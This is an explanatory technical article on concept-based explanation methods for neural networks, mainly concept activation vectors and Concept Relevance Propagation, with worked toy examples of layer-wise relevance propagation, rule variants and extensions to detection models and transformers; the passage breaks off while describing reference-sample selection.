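# Concept Relevance Propagation and Concept Activation Vectors: Explaining AI Decisions by Human-Understandable Concepts

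## What concept-based explanations answer

Concept-based explanations describe the behaviour of a trained neural network through properties people can name, such as "striped", "fur" or "wheels", instead of through pixels or other raw inputs. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) defines a concept as a high-level attribute of the data whose meaning a person sets. Two concept-based methods are concept activation vectors (CAVs) and Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP). CAV analysis starts with a concept that a person defines by examples and measures how a class score responds to it. CRP starts with units inside the network and splits one prediction into the parts that pass through them. Both methods work on a trained network without retraining it.

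### What a heatmap leaves out

When an image classifier labels a photograph "zebra", a common way to explain the prediction is an attribution map, a heatmap that assigns each part of the input a share in that prediction. If the map is brightest over the animal's flank, the user knows which pixels counted and can discount some explanations, such as that the classifier relied on the grass in the background. But the stripes, the black-and-white contrast, the short coat and the curve of the body all occupy the same pixels, so the map cannot show which of them mattered.

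The same difficulty arises with real networks. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, computed a map for a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a bird with a black eye and a red stripe on its head. The map highlighted the head, mostly the eye and the stripe. It did not show whether colour or shape had mattered, or how much the head counted compared with the feathers. Maps for other birds also almost always highlighted the head or upper body, so they showed little about what distinguished one species from another.

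Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, raise two further objections. Each map covers a single picture, so users have to go through many maps by hand to learn about a class. They also can't choose which concept a map highlights. If a cat's ears are brighter in one map than in another, it is hard to conclude how much ears matter for "cat" in general.

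### The parts of a network

A network computes its output in a sequence of steps called layers. The numbers a layer computes for one input are its activations. Most of this work uses convolutional networks, a type of image classifier in which a layer consists of many small filters that slide across the whole image. The output of one filter over all positions is a channel, which can be drawn as a coarse picture that is bright wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities.

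A gradient is the rate at which one number changes when another changes slightly. If raising an activation by 0.1 raises the zebra logit by 0.2, the gradient of the logit with respect to that activation is 2. Some attribution maps, known as saliency maps, consist of gradients with respect to pixels,

$$\frac{\partial h_k(x)}{\partial x_{a,b}},$$

where $h_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$ for input $x$, and $x_{a,b}$ is the pixel at position $(a,b)$. Concept methods move the analysis from the pixels to a layer in the middle of the network, where activations may correspond to something more meaningful than the brightness of a dot.

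A toy network makes this concrete. Let one layer have three channels, which respond to stripes, grass and printed text, and let $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ be their activations averaged over the image. Let the zebra logit be

$$h = 2a_1 + a_2 + 0 \cdot a_3 .$$

A photograph with a watermark in the corner gives activations of 4 for stripes, 1 for grass and 5 for text. The logit is 8 + 1 + 0 = 9, so stripes contribute eight ninths of it and grass one ninth. Text contributes nothing, although its channel has the highest activation.

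### Encoded, used, and where

The toy network allows three separate questions about any concept.

1. Is the concept encoded, meaning that a person could read it from the activations? Text is: a high $a_3$ gives away the watermark.
2. Is the concept used for this class, meaning that the output depends on it? Text is not, because the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to $a_3$ is zero.
3. Where in this input does the concept act? For stripes, the first channel before averaging gives a rough answer, since it is bright over the flank.

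*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) answers the first two questions with different measurements. It tests whether a concept is encoded by measuring how accurately a simple classifier can separate the activations of inputs with the concept from those without it. To test whether the class uses the concept, it measures how the logit changes when the activations move in the concept's direction. Answering the third question requires a map restricted to one concept, which CRP produces and the original CAV method does not.

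People easily mistake an answer to the first question for an answer to the second. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) inserted a synthetic microscope-lens artifact into photographs of skin lesions. They trained one classifier on images without the artifact and another on data in which 40% of the melanoma images contained it, then ran both on the same test images, some of which contained it. The early layers of both networks encoded the artifact because it was present in the images. In the later layers, it faded out of the clean network but kept a large share in the other network through to the logit. A test on an early layer alone would have found the artifact in both networks and would not have shown that only one relied on it.

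### One channel or a direction across many

In the toy network, each concept has its own channel. CRP makes the same simplification. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies CRP outside photography, to a network whose outputs stand for cell types. It treats each filter as one concept and blocks all other channels of the layer during the backward pass. Treating filters as concepts is practical because the channels already exist and nobody has to label anything.

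Fong and Vedaldi (2018) point out in *Net2Vec* that a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are things to tell apart in a complex scene, so at least some concepts must be represented by combinations of channels rather than single channels. They tested this with more than 60,000 images labelled for 1,197 concepts, comparing the best single channel with a weighted combination of channels. Combinations did better on average, and up to four times better for some colours. In detecting whether a concept appeared in an image, performance levelled off at around 50 channels for most categories of concept and at about 15 for scenes. Many channels also contributed to several concepts.

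Those experiments used older networks, but the problem persists in newer ones. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) studied six vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a grid of patches. They trained sparse autoencoders rather than analysing single neurons, because single neurons in such models often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that re-expresses the model's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary.

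A direction specifies how to change many activations at once. In the toy layer, (1, 0, 0) is the stripes channel alone, while (0.8, 0.6, 0) raises stripes and grass together. A CAV is a direction computed from examples. For a convolutional layer, Kim and colleagues put the activations at all positions of all channels into one list, so a CAV for a layer with 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels has 100,352 entries. A single channel is a special case of a direction, and on that basis *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes CRP and the CAV method in one scheme. CRP selects part of what the layer already computes, whereas the CAV method learns a new readout over the whole layer.

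Achtibat and colleagues accept the point. They treat single channels as concepts in most of their experiments, but write that sets of channels can generally be assumed to encode a concept, and CRP can follow several channels together. Treating a concept as a channel or as a direction is therefore a working assumption, and a poor fit affects everything computed afterwards.

### One prediction or a whole class

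A local explanation concerns a single input, as in "Stripes on the flank supplied most of this photograph's zebra score." A global explanation, such as "The zebra logit tends to rise with stripes," describes the model's general behaviour, either across all the data or within a subgroup such as one class. Neither kind follows from the other; for example, a classifier may respond to stripes in nearly all zebra photographs and still identify one backlit zebra by its outline.

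Kim and colleagues designed Testing with CAVs (TCAV) to give global explanations. It measures the fraction of a class's inputs for which the class's logit rises along the concept's direction. In two widely used image classifiers, they found, as expected, that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras. They also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", the sort of class-wide bias that no single heatmap would establish.

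CRP extends a local method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP, 2015), which passes an output score backwards through the layers in proportion to each unit's contribution. The share that reaches a pixel, neuron or channel is its relevance. CRP restricts the backward pass to chosen channels to produce a separate map for each one. Achtibat and colleagues add reference samples to show what a channel stands for. These are dataset images that illustrate what the channel responds to or is used for. For the Northern Flicker, this analysis identified a dotted texture on the bird's torso as the most relevant feature, although the ordinary map had drawn attention to the head.

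The division is not strict. One can calculate the response to a CAV for a single image, but Achtibat and colleagues warn that such values are unstable in very deep networks, where gradients are noisy. Some newer methods are designed for both levels. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) combines CAVs with LRP to map concepts in individual images, then averages the results over a class.

### Choosing between the two methods

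The CAV paper appeared as a preprint in 2017 and at a conference in 2018. The CRP paper followed as a preprint in 2022 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. The choice between the two methods depends mostly on what the user has available and whether they already have a suspicion to test.

| | CAVs with TCAV | CRP |
|---|---|---|
| The user supplies | A trained network, a layer, examples with and without the concept, and inputs of the class | A trained network, an input, a class to explain, and a dataset for reference samples |
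| What comes out | A direction for the concept, and a score from 0 to 1 for the class | A relevance score and a heatmap for each chosen channel |
| Scope | A whole class | One prediction, with reference samples from the wider dataset |
| Who names the concept | The user, before the analysis, by choosing examples | The user, after the analysis, by looking at reference samples |
| Best suited to | Testing a concept the user already suspects | Finding concepts the user had not thought of |

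A CAV does not need many examples. Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine to study the class "dumbbell", and found that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tried. The main limitation of TCAV is that it can only test concepts somebody thought to include. If nobody assembles a set of watermarked images, TCAV will not reveal that a network relies on watermarks.

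CRP avoids that limitation but has a different one, because a person names each concept from their impression of a handful of pictures. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that labels such as "red spot" and "black eyes" are their own subjective readings. People can misread a concept without noticing. When Colin and colleagues asked people to describe features of six models in words, people were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet their independent descriptions of those features agreed the least. The features in that study came from sparse autoencoders rather than CRP channels, but people name both in much the same way.

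### Two conditions for a sound result

Whichever method one picks, the interpretation depends on two conditions.

Concept distinctiveness means that the vector or channel standing for a concept represents only that concept. When it represents others too, the concepts are entangled. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a collection of celebrity portraits. Beards and neckties often appear together in photographs of men, so the CAVs for "beard" and "necktie" point in similar directions. A class that responds to the "necktie" vector might therefore be responding to beards. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) traces this mistake to the label. Calling a vector "striped" assumes that it represents only stripes, but it may also represent "red". Some overlap is normal, however. Kim and colleagues expect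 related concepts such as brown hair and black hair to have similar vectors, and use the overlap for finer comparisons. Distinctiveness is a matter of degree, and how much of it an analysis needs depends on the claim it is meant to support.

Class relevance means that the prediction for the class depends on the concept. Suppose a network diagnoses a brain disease from scans, and patients in the auditing dataset, the labelled inputs used to examine the network, have lower incomes than healthy people. Rane and colleagues caution that a CAV can then give income high importance just because it correlates with the diagnosis, even if the network doesn't use income. Income may also look important if the network relies on sex and sex correlates with income in the data.

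CRP starts from the class score and passes relevance back in proportion to contributions, so a channel with no influence on the class, like the text channel in the toy network, receives none. CRP's weaker point tends to be distinctiveness, because a channel may have contributed through something other than what its reference samples suggest. An analysis with CAVs, by contrast, has to establish both distinctiveness and influence on the class, and meeting one condition does not guarantee the other. For example, a vector that isolated income perfectly would not show whether the network uses income to make the diagnosis.

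## Tracing one prediction through chosen channels

CRP is LRP with one step added, and both calculations are short enough to do by hand on a small network.

### Splitting a score layer by layer

When a network computes its output, each neuron $j$ multiplies the activations $a_i$ from the layer below by learned weights $w_{ij}$ and adds up the products:

$$z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}.$$

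The product $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to neuron $j$. A nonlinear function then turns $z_j$ into neuron $j$'s activation. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

LRP runs through the same connections in reverse. It takes the logit of one class as the relevance of that output. It then divides the relevance $R_j$ of each neuron among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, and adds up what each unit $i$ receives from all the neurons above it:

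$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

Relevance passes through the nonlinear function unchanged.

A made-up network has two inputs (1 and 2), two hidden channels ("fur" and "eye"), and one output ("dog"). It has no nonlinear function, to keep the arithmetic simple.

- fur = 1·1 + 1·2 = 3
- eye = 2·1 − 0.5·2 = 1
- dog = 2·3 + 1·1 = 7

The fur channel contributes 6 to the dog score of 7 and the eye channel contributes 1, so their relevances are 6 and 1. Fur's activation of 3 consists of 1 from the first input and 2 from the second, so its relevance of 6 splits into 2 and 4. Eye's activation of 1 consists of 2 and −1, so its relevance of 1 splits into 2 and −1. The second input's share is negative because it lowered the eye activation and, through it, the dog score. Adding each input's shares gives an LRP map of (4, 3).

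The relevances sum to 7 at the output, in the hidden layer and at the inputs. This property is called conservation, and it follows directly from the rule. The contributions $z_{ij}$ to a neuron sum to $z_j$, so the neuron hands on exactly the relevance it received:

$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{R_j}{z_j}\sum_i z_{ij} = R_j .$$

Since this holds for every neuron in a layer, the layer below ends up with the same total.

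A simple way to check the map is to remove an input and measure how far the score falls. Setting the first input to zero lowers the dog score by 4, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 3. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that LRP always agrees with this leave-one-out test in a purely linear network. The two can disagree once a network contains nonlinear functions or multiplies activations together.

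### Keeping only one concept's share

LRP already uses a mask at the output, where it starts from one class's logit and sets the others to zero. Achtibat and colleagues apply the same mask to hidden layers. The user specifies a condition set $\theta$, which lists the class to explain and the channels to keep, and the propagation rule becomes

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}(x\,|\,\theta\cup\theta_l) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\cdot\sum_{c\in\theta_l}\delta_{jc}\cdot R_j(x\,|\,\theta).$$

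Here $\theta_l$ is the set of conditions for layer $l$, and $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if condition $c$ selects neuron $j$ and 0 otherwise. The sum is therefore 1 for each selected neuron and 0 for every other neuron in the layer, so only the selected neurons keep their relevance. In layers without conditions, all neurons keep their relevance. In a convolutional layer, the conditions select whole channels, so a selected channel keeps its relevance at every position in the image.

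In the dog network, masking the eye channel leaves the fur map, and masking the fur channel leaves the eye map.

| | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur map | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Eye map | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| LRP map | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The first input ranks higher in the LRP map, but the second ranks higher in the fur map. Fur supplies six sevenths of the score, and two thirds of that comes from the second input. A user with only the LRP map would instead look to the first input for the main evidence of a dog.

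The total of a conditional map measures how much the concept contributed to this prediction:

$$R(x\,|\,\theta) = \sum_i R_i(x\,|\,\theta).$$

Because LRP conserves relevance, the fur map's total of 6 equals the relevance the fur channel received when the pass reached its layer. One ordinary LRP pass is therefore enough to rank all the channels in a layer, and only the channels worth inspecting need their own masked pass.

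The brightest part of a heatmap may not match the channel with the most total relevance. In a dog photograph that Achtibat and colleagues analysed, the fur channel had more relevance than the eye channel, yet the ordinary heatmap was brightest at the eye. This is because the eye channel's relevance was concentrated on a few pixels, while the fur channel's was spread thinly over much of the animal.

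### Regions of the image and conditions in several layers

Summing a conditional map over part of the image gives the concept's contribution in that region. In the dog network, fur and eye each contribute 2 at the first input, while at the second fur contributes 4 and eye −1. Achtibat and colleagues use these regional sums to draw a "concept atlas", in which they divide the image into patches of similar pixels and colour each patch by its highest-scoring channel. For the Northern Flicker, the channels they named "red spot" and "black eyes" scored highest on the head, and two "dots" channels covered most of the upper body. The "red spot" channel also came second in the tail, where the bird has a red stripe that is easy to overlook. Regional sums can also be computed for a suspicious area, such as a watermark, to find which channels contribute most there.

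A condition set may name several channels. Within one layer, conditions combine like a logical OR, so keeping both fur and eye gives the sum of their maps, which here is the full LRP map. Across layers, they combine like an AND, because relevance has to pass through a chosen unit in each of those layers. If a lower layer had a "brown" channel, conditions on "brown", "fur" and "dog" would isolate the part of the dog score that ran through brown and then through fur. A high value for this path would not mean that the network could not recognise a dog without both features, because other paths might have been enough.

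### Breaking a concept into simpler ones

A channel in a high layer is itself a combination of channels from the layer below, and the propagation rule shows which of them mattered in a given image. CRP masks every channel of the high layer except $j$, propagates one layer down, and adds up the relevance that reaches each lower channel $i$ over all positions:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \sum_{s,\,t} R_{(i,s)\leftarrow(j,t)},$$

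where $t$ runs over the positions in the high layer and $s$ over those in the low one. Repeating this for the strongest lower channels produces a concept composition graph.

Achtibat and colleagues drew such a graph for a photograph of a bee eater, a brightly coloured bird, as classified by VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network. They used reference samples to name channel 102, a highly relevant channel in one of the last convolutional layers, "animal on branch". Starting from this channel, they followed the two strongest sources at each step. Some of these related to the branch, such as "wood (horizontal)" and "brown, knobby", and others to the plumage, such as "colorful feathers" and "colorful threads". The graph explains why the channel had a high value in this photograph. Another image could activate it through different channels, such as ones for fur instead of feathers, and would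 need its own graph.

Going down one layer at a time can also miss the most important combination of channels. Suppose channels A and B in a high layer have relevances of 6 and 5. A passes 3 to each of two lower channels, and B passes all 5 to one. A search that takes the strongest channel first picks A and finds a connection worth 3, but it misses B's connection, which is worth 5 and is the strongest in the network. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) describes layer-by-layer concept analysis as a greedy search of this kind and proposes scoring combinations directly.

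### Which quantity LRP and CRP compute

Their framework starts from walks. A walk is a path that visits one neuron in each layer, from an input to the output, and the relevances of all walks sum to one. The dog network has four walks, with the following shares:

- first input, fur, dog: 2/7
- second input, fur, dog: 4/7
- first input, eye, dog: 2/7
- second input, eye, dog: −1/7

The relevance of any set of neurons is the sum over the walks that pass through them. The rules for combining relevances are those of probability, except that a relevance may be negative. Xiong and colleagues use this to identify what each method computes:

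| Method | Quantity | In the dog network |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | $R(\text{input}, \text{class})$ | 4/7 and 3/7 for the two inputs |
| Relevance of a concept | $R(\text{channel}, \text{class})$ | 6/7 for fur, 1/7 for eye |
| CRP | $R(\text{input}, \text{channel}, \text{class})$ | 4/7 for the second input through fur |

An LRP map is therefore the sum of the CRP maps of all the channels in a layer. A CRP map has the form of a joint probability, so it depends on both how important the channel is and where its evidence lies. The corresponding conditional quantity is the second input's share of fur's relevance, which is 4/6. Rescaling each heatmap to its own maximum hides the difference between a channel with a total relevance of 6 and one with a total of 1, so the user also needs to see the totals.

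Xiong and colleagues tested whether joint relevance across two layers matches what happens when one intervenes on the network. For two groups of neurons A and B, they measured

$$f(x) - f(x;\setminus A) - f(x;\setminus B) + f(x;\setminus A,B),$$

where $f(x;\setminus A)$ is the class output with group A removed. The expression isolates the part of the output that needs both groups. On a small digit classifier, joint relevance had a correlation of 0.95 with this measure, against 0.46 for simply adding up the groups' separate LRP relevances. For pairs of channels in VGG-16, over 100 photographs, the correlations were 0.53 and almost exactly zero. When they grouped neurons into clusters by activation instead, the advantage shrank to 0.40 against 0.33. They did not include the greedy layer-by-layer search among the methods compared, so the experiment does not show how often a composition graph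 misses the strongest combination.

### The propagation rule and how it goes wrong

The basic rule divides by $z_j$, which can be close to zero when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. For example, if the eye channel's second weight changes from −0.5 to −0.95 and the channel gains a bias of 0.9 (a constant added whatever the input), its activation is still 2 − 1.9 + 0.9 = 1, and the dog score is still 7. But the contributions from the inputs now sum to only 0.1, so the shares are 2/0.1 = 20 and −1.9/0.1 = −19. The full LRP map becomes (22, −15), although removing the inputs one at a time would lower the score by only 4 and 2.1. The map still sums to 7, so checking conservation would not reveal the problem.

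The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator to keep it away from zero:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j .$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, the eye channel's shares fall to 10 and −9.5. These sum to 0.5, so half of the channel's relevance is lost. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.4, the shares are 4 and −3.8, and four fifths is lost. A larger $\varepsilon$ gives a map with less extreme values, but the map accounts for less of the score.

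The gamma rule strengthens positive weights by replacing $w_{ij}$ with $w_{ij} + \gamma\max(0, w_{ij})$ in both the numerator and the denominator. With $\gamma = 1$, the shares become about 1.9 and −0.9. Both contributions still receive a share, but evidence against the class counts for less than it did in the forward pass. As $\gamma$ grows, the rule approaches the z⁺ rule, which divides relevance among positive contributions only and here gives shares of 1 and 0.

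That change can alter the conclusion even when relevance values don't explode. In the original dog network, the basic rule gives (4, 3), the gamma rule with $\gamma$ = 0.5 gives (3.5, 3.5), and the z⁺ rule gives (3, 4). The fur map is (2, 4) under all three rules because fur has no negative weights. The results differ only because each rule handles the second input's negative effect on eye differently.

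Another family, the alpha-beta rule, weights positive contributions by $\alpha$ and negative ones by $\beta$, and conserves relevance only if $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Xiong and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, on 100-step sequences in which only step 80 determined the label. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0$, which break this condition, each backward step multiplied the total relevance, and the earliest steps received enormous scores. After they rescaled each step to conserve the total, step 80 scored highest.

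Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, compared the rules on four vision models. They switched off a layer's channels in order of relevance, starting with the highest, and measured how much the output changed. They also measured how much the channel scores varied between predictions of the same class, as a sign of noise. Finally, they counted how many channels a person would have to study to cover 80% of the total relevance. The table gives the results for two of the models, DeepLabV3+ first and YOLOv6 second.

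| Channels ranked by | Effect of switching off top channels (higher is better) | Variation within a class | Channels needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, epsilon rule | 3.24 / 1.45 | 0.65 / 0.94 | 38% / 23% |
| LRP, gamma rule | 2.78 / 1.34 | 0.28 / 0.56 | 34% / 18% |
| LRP, z⁺ rule | 2.52 / 1.20 | 0.19 / 0.39 | 43% / 22% |
| Gradient | 3.66 / 1.09 | 0.56 / 0.98 | 43% / 27% |
| Maximum activation | 2.10 / 0.83 | 0.09 / 0.22 | 63% / 44% |

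Activation did worst on the first measure for all four models, because a channel can be active without affecting the detection. Among the LRP rules, epsilon usually found the most influential channels but also produced the noisiest scores, so Dreyer and colleagues recommend gamma as a compromise. Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, also found epsilon the best LRP rule in switching-off tests. But they note that for convolutional networks, rules such as z⁺ do better in evaluations that check whether relevance falls on the right object. Many users assign different rules to different parts of the network. For VGG-16, for example, Xiong and colleagues followed the CRP paper in using z⁺ for convolutional layers and epsilon for most others.

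### Choosing the layer and the output score

Channels in low layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and channels in high layers to objects or their parts. Achtibat and colleagues picked layers arbitrarily for their illustrations, so their results don't show how to find the layer where a given concept is clearest. If the layer is too low, "fur" is split across dozens of edge detectors, and if it is too high, "fur" may already be merged with "animal". Noise also depends on depth. In one of Dreyer and colleagues' models, gradient and epsilon scores varied most in the lower layers.

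Each layer's relevances account for the same score of 7, so adding a texture channel's share in a low layer to fur's share in a high one counts some of the evidence twice. Masking a layer stops only the relevance that passes through it, so if a network has a parallel path or a connection that skips the layer, relevance can reach the input without being masked. Heydari and colleagues faced this problem with a network of three parallel branches. They tested its concepts only in the last four convolutional layers, after the branches had merged, because it was unclear how to evaluate concepts in parallel layers.

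The meaning of a relevance map depends on the output score from which the backward pass starts. Starting from all class outputs at once mixes evidence for different classes, so the sign of a relevance value loses its meaning. Even when the pass starts from a single class, a channel's relevance can change sign depending on which class is chosen. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels that were all active on images of buttons and keys. For the class "remote control", two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and one for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For "laptop computer", the signs were almost reversed. The fourth channel was active on the remote control but received no relevance there, though it did matter for "typewriter keyboard".

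The relevances for one class's logit also don't explain why the model scored that class above another. That requires comparing the relevances for both classes. For example, a channel that raises the "laptop" and "remote control" logits by the same amount is relevant to both but has no effect on which is higher.

### Segmentation and object detection

A classifier outputs one score per class, but a segmentation model outputs a score for every class at every pixel, and an object detector outputs a set of scores for each bounding box it proposes. An ordinary heatmap adds little for segmentation or detection, since it often just reproduces the shape of the predicted object. Dreyer and colleagues adapted CRP to these models as L-CRP, which keeps the same masking and propagation and changes only the starting relevance.

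For segmentation, they place a relevance of 1 at every output pixel where the chosen class has the highest score and 0 everywhere else. A user can restrict this further, for instance to the wheels of a bus. The total relevance then equals the number of selected pixels rather than a logit, so raw totals from a large object and a small one are not comparable. For detection, the pass starts from the class score of one box:

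$$R_{(b,c)} = \delta_{bk}\,\delta_{cy}\,f_c(x),$$

where $k$ is the chosen box and $y$ its class. Two dogs in one photograph thus get separate explanations. The box's coordinates play no part in the starting value, so the result explains why the box has the label "dog" and leaves open why its edges lie where they do.

Because these datasets mark where each object is, Dreyer and colleagues could measure how much a concept relies on the background. They calculated the fraction of a channel's positive relevance that fell outside the object, then altered the image backgrounds and checked whether the channel's relevance changed to match. The correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.55 to 0.80 across the four models. Activation maps gave somewhat lower correlations, from 0.50 to 0.71. They also greatly overestimated background use, because a channel for giraffe skin becomes active on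 every giraffe in the picture, not only the one in the bounding box.

The analysis showed that YOLOv6 used channels for dogs when it detected frisbees. In one photograph, the detector missed the frisbee after the researchers painted out the dog. Switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee logit by about 6% in images with a dog and had no significant effect in images without one. The dog's influence was therefore modest on average but enough to change a borderline detection. Detecting surfboards depended more on people than detecting people did on surfboards. This fits the training data, where 97% of surfboards appeared with a person but only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard.

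Heydari and colleagues applied the approach to drone images of floods, with one model that outlines flooded areas and another that detects cars. The flood model, PIDNet, needed a new propagation rule because it multiplies the output of one branch (the signal) by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 computed by another branch. Their rule gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate because, they argue, the gate only modulates the signal. The rule conserves relevance, but a concept that acts only by opening or closing a gate gets no relevance there, even if the output depends on it.

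They then represented each training prediction as a vector of channel relevances and clustered the vectors. Car detections formed four groups. Three contained white cars, dark cars and red ambulances respectively, and for each the model relied on vehicle parts of the matching colour. The fourth, with 11% of the training examples, held assorted blurry cars, for which the model made little use of the channels common to the other groups. The method flags a new prediction as an outlier if it fits its nearest cluster poorly. In one example, the detector mistook a roof window for a white car. The method flagged this prediction because the channel for "white vehicle side windows" had far more relevance than was typical of the cluster. This is a single example, and the study doesn't report how many errors the method catches or how many correct detections it flags.

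### Transformers

The gate problem is more serious in transformers, the architecture behind large language models and many recent vision models. A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image. In an attention layer, each token's new representation is a weighted average of value vectors $V$ from all tokens. The network also computes the weights from the input, by comparing a query vector from one token with a key vector from another. The softmax function then turns the resulting scores $Z$ into positive weights $A$ that sum to one. The output is $O = AV$, where both $A$ and $V$ depend on the input, whereas LRP's basic rule assumes activations multiplied by fixed weights.

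Early adaptations of LRP to transformers covered only part of the network. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to score attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer, and stopped the backward pass before it reached the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and LayerNorm, a step that rescales activations, as the main causes of unreliable explanations, and proposed more stable rules for both. Its method, known as CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance to the values. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations also left out the MLP blocks, the feed-forward layers between attention layers.

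Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, give half of the relevance to the attention weights instead. Suppose a token puts weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on two tokens whose values are 4 and 8. The output is 3 + 2 = 5. With a relevance of 5, CP-LRP assigns 3 and 2 to the two values. AttnLRP assigns 1.5 and 1 to the values and the same amounts to the two attention weights. It then carries the relevance of the weights back through softmax with a linear approximation,

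$$R_{Z_{ji}} = Z_{ji}\Big(R_{A_{ji}} - A_{ji}\sum_{i'} R_{A_{ji'}}\Big),$$

and divides the result equally between queries and keys. The explanation can thus cover why a token attended to another as well as what it took from it. *AttnLRP* reports more faithful attributions than alternative methods on language models including LLaMa 2 and Mixtral 8x7b and on vision transformers, at about the cost of one backward pass.

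Splitting a product's relevance equally between its two factors makes the explanation depend on the order of multiplication. You and colleagues show this with the function $x_1x_2x_3$ at the values 2, 3 and 4. A network that computes $(x_1x_2)x_3 = 24$ first gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the bracket, so the relevances are 6, 6 and 12. A network that computes the same function as $x_1(x_2x_3)$ gives 12, 6 and 6. For a pair of digit classifiers that had identical weights and differed only in the order of multiplication, AttnLRP's attributions had a correlation of 0.79. A method that depends only on the function would have reached 1.

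You and colleagues also compared both methods with leave-one-out scores on BERT, an older language model they had trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. On short texts, CP-LRP agreed better, with a correlation of 0.52 against 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews the two were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Bypassing softmax helped most in the middle and later layers. These correlations do not show which method is better, because leave-one-out scores need not add up to the model's output. In the example above, each of the three inputs gets a score of 24, which makes 72 in total, although the output is 24. When You and colleagues removed words in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better on the short texts and CP-LRP on the long ones.

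Later work has addressed other gaps. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignore positional encoding, which specifies each token's position. This breaks conservation and loses the relevance of word order and structure. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which avoids the need to write rules for each new architecture by working on the record of elementary operations that deep-learning software keeps to compute gradients. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies a fast form of attention LRP to forecasting models, multiplying each input by a gradient computed with modified local rules. The dog network shows why this shortcut works, since multiplying its gradients of 4 and 1.5 by the inputs 1 and 2 gives the LRP map of (4, 3).

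Layer-wise relevance propagation also gives every internal unit a relevance score, which is useful for concept analysis. The documentation of the AttnLRP software, LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, suggests using these scores to find the neurons or sparse-autoencoder features that matter for a prediction, and labelling them from the inputs that activate them most. Transformers have no convolutional channels, so these units serve as the candidate concepts instead. The choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP affects which concepts an analysis can find. If a feature influences the output only by directing attention to another token, CP-LRP assigns it no relevance through the attention weights, while AttnLRP can assign it some.

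## Finding out what a channel responds to

CRP can show that channel 210 contributed most to a prediction, but this doesn't help the user until someone works out what the channel stands for. The usual way to do that is to collect images that the channel responds to strongly and look for what they have in common.

### Collecting reference samples

Achtibat and colleagues find reference samples in five steps:

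1. Run every image in a dataset through the network and back with LRP, recording each channel's activation and relevance.
2. For each channel, sort the images by one of these two quantities and keep the top few, often eight.
3. Crop each image to the receptive field of the highest-scoring position, which is the part of the image that can affect that position at all.
4. Compute a conditional map for the channel and black out everything below a threshold, such as 40% of the map's maximum.
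5. Name what the remaining pieces share.

The first four steps only need to be done once per network. They took about 50 minutes on one graphics card for 50,000 images and all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 network. After that, ranking the channels for a new photograph and drawing the top maps took less than a second.

The map in step 4 shows where the pattern occurs if it starts from the channel's own activations, and where the pattern contributed to a class if it starts from that class's score.

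Cropping and masking the reference samples can change the name a person gives to a channel's concept. One channel's samples included a bird with a red dot on its head and a drill with a bright blue spark. Achtibat and colleagues say these details distracted them. The masked versions showed that the channel was responding to the stripes on the bird's breast and to thin, hair-like sparks beside the drill.

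### Sorting by activation or by relevance

Activation maximization (ActMax) looks for the inputs that activate a channel most. Some versions generate an image from scratch, but people find such images harder to interpret than photographs, so Achtibat and colleagues select from existing data. A channel has one activation $z_i$ at each position $i$, and the score for an image $x$ can be either their sum or their maximum:

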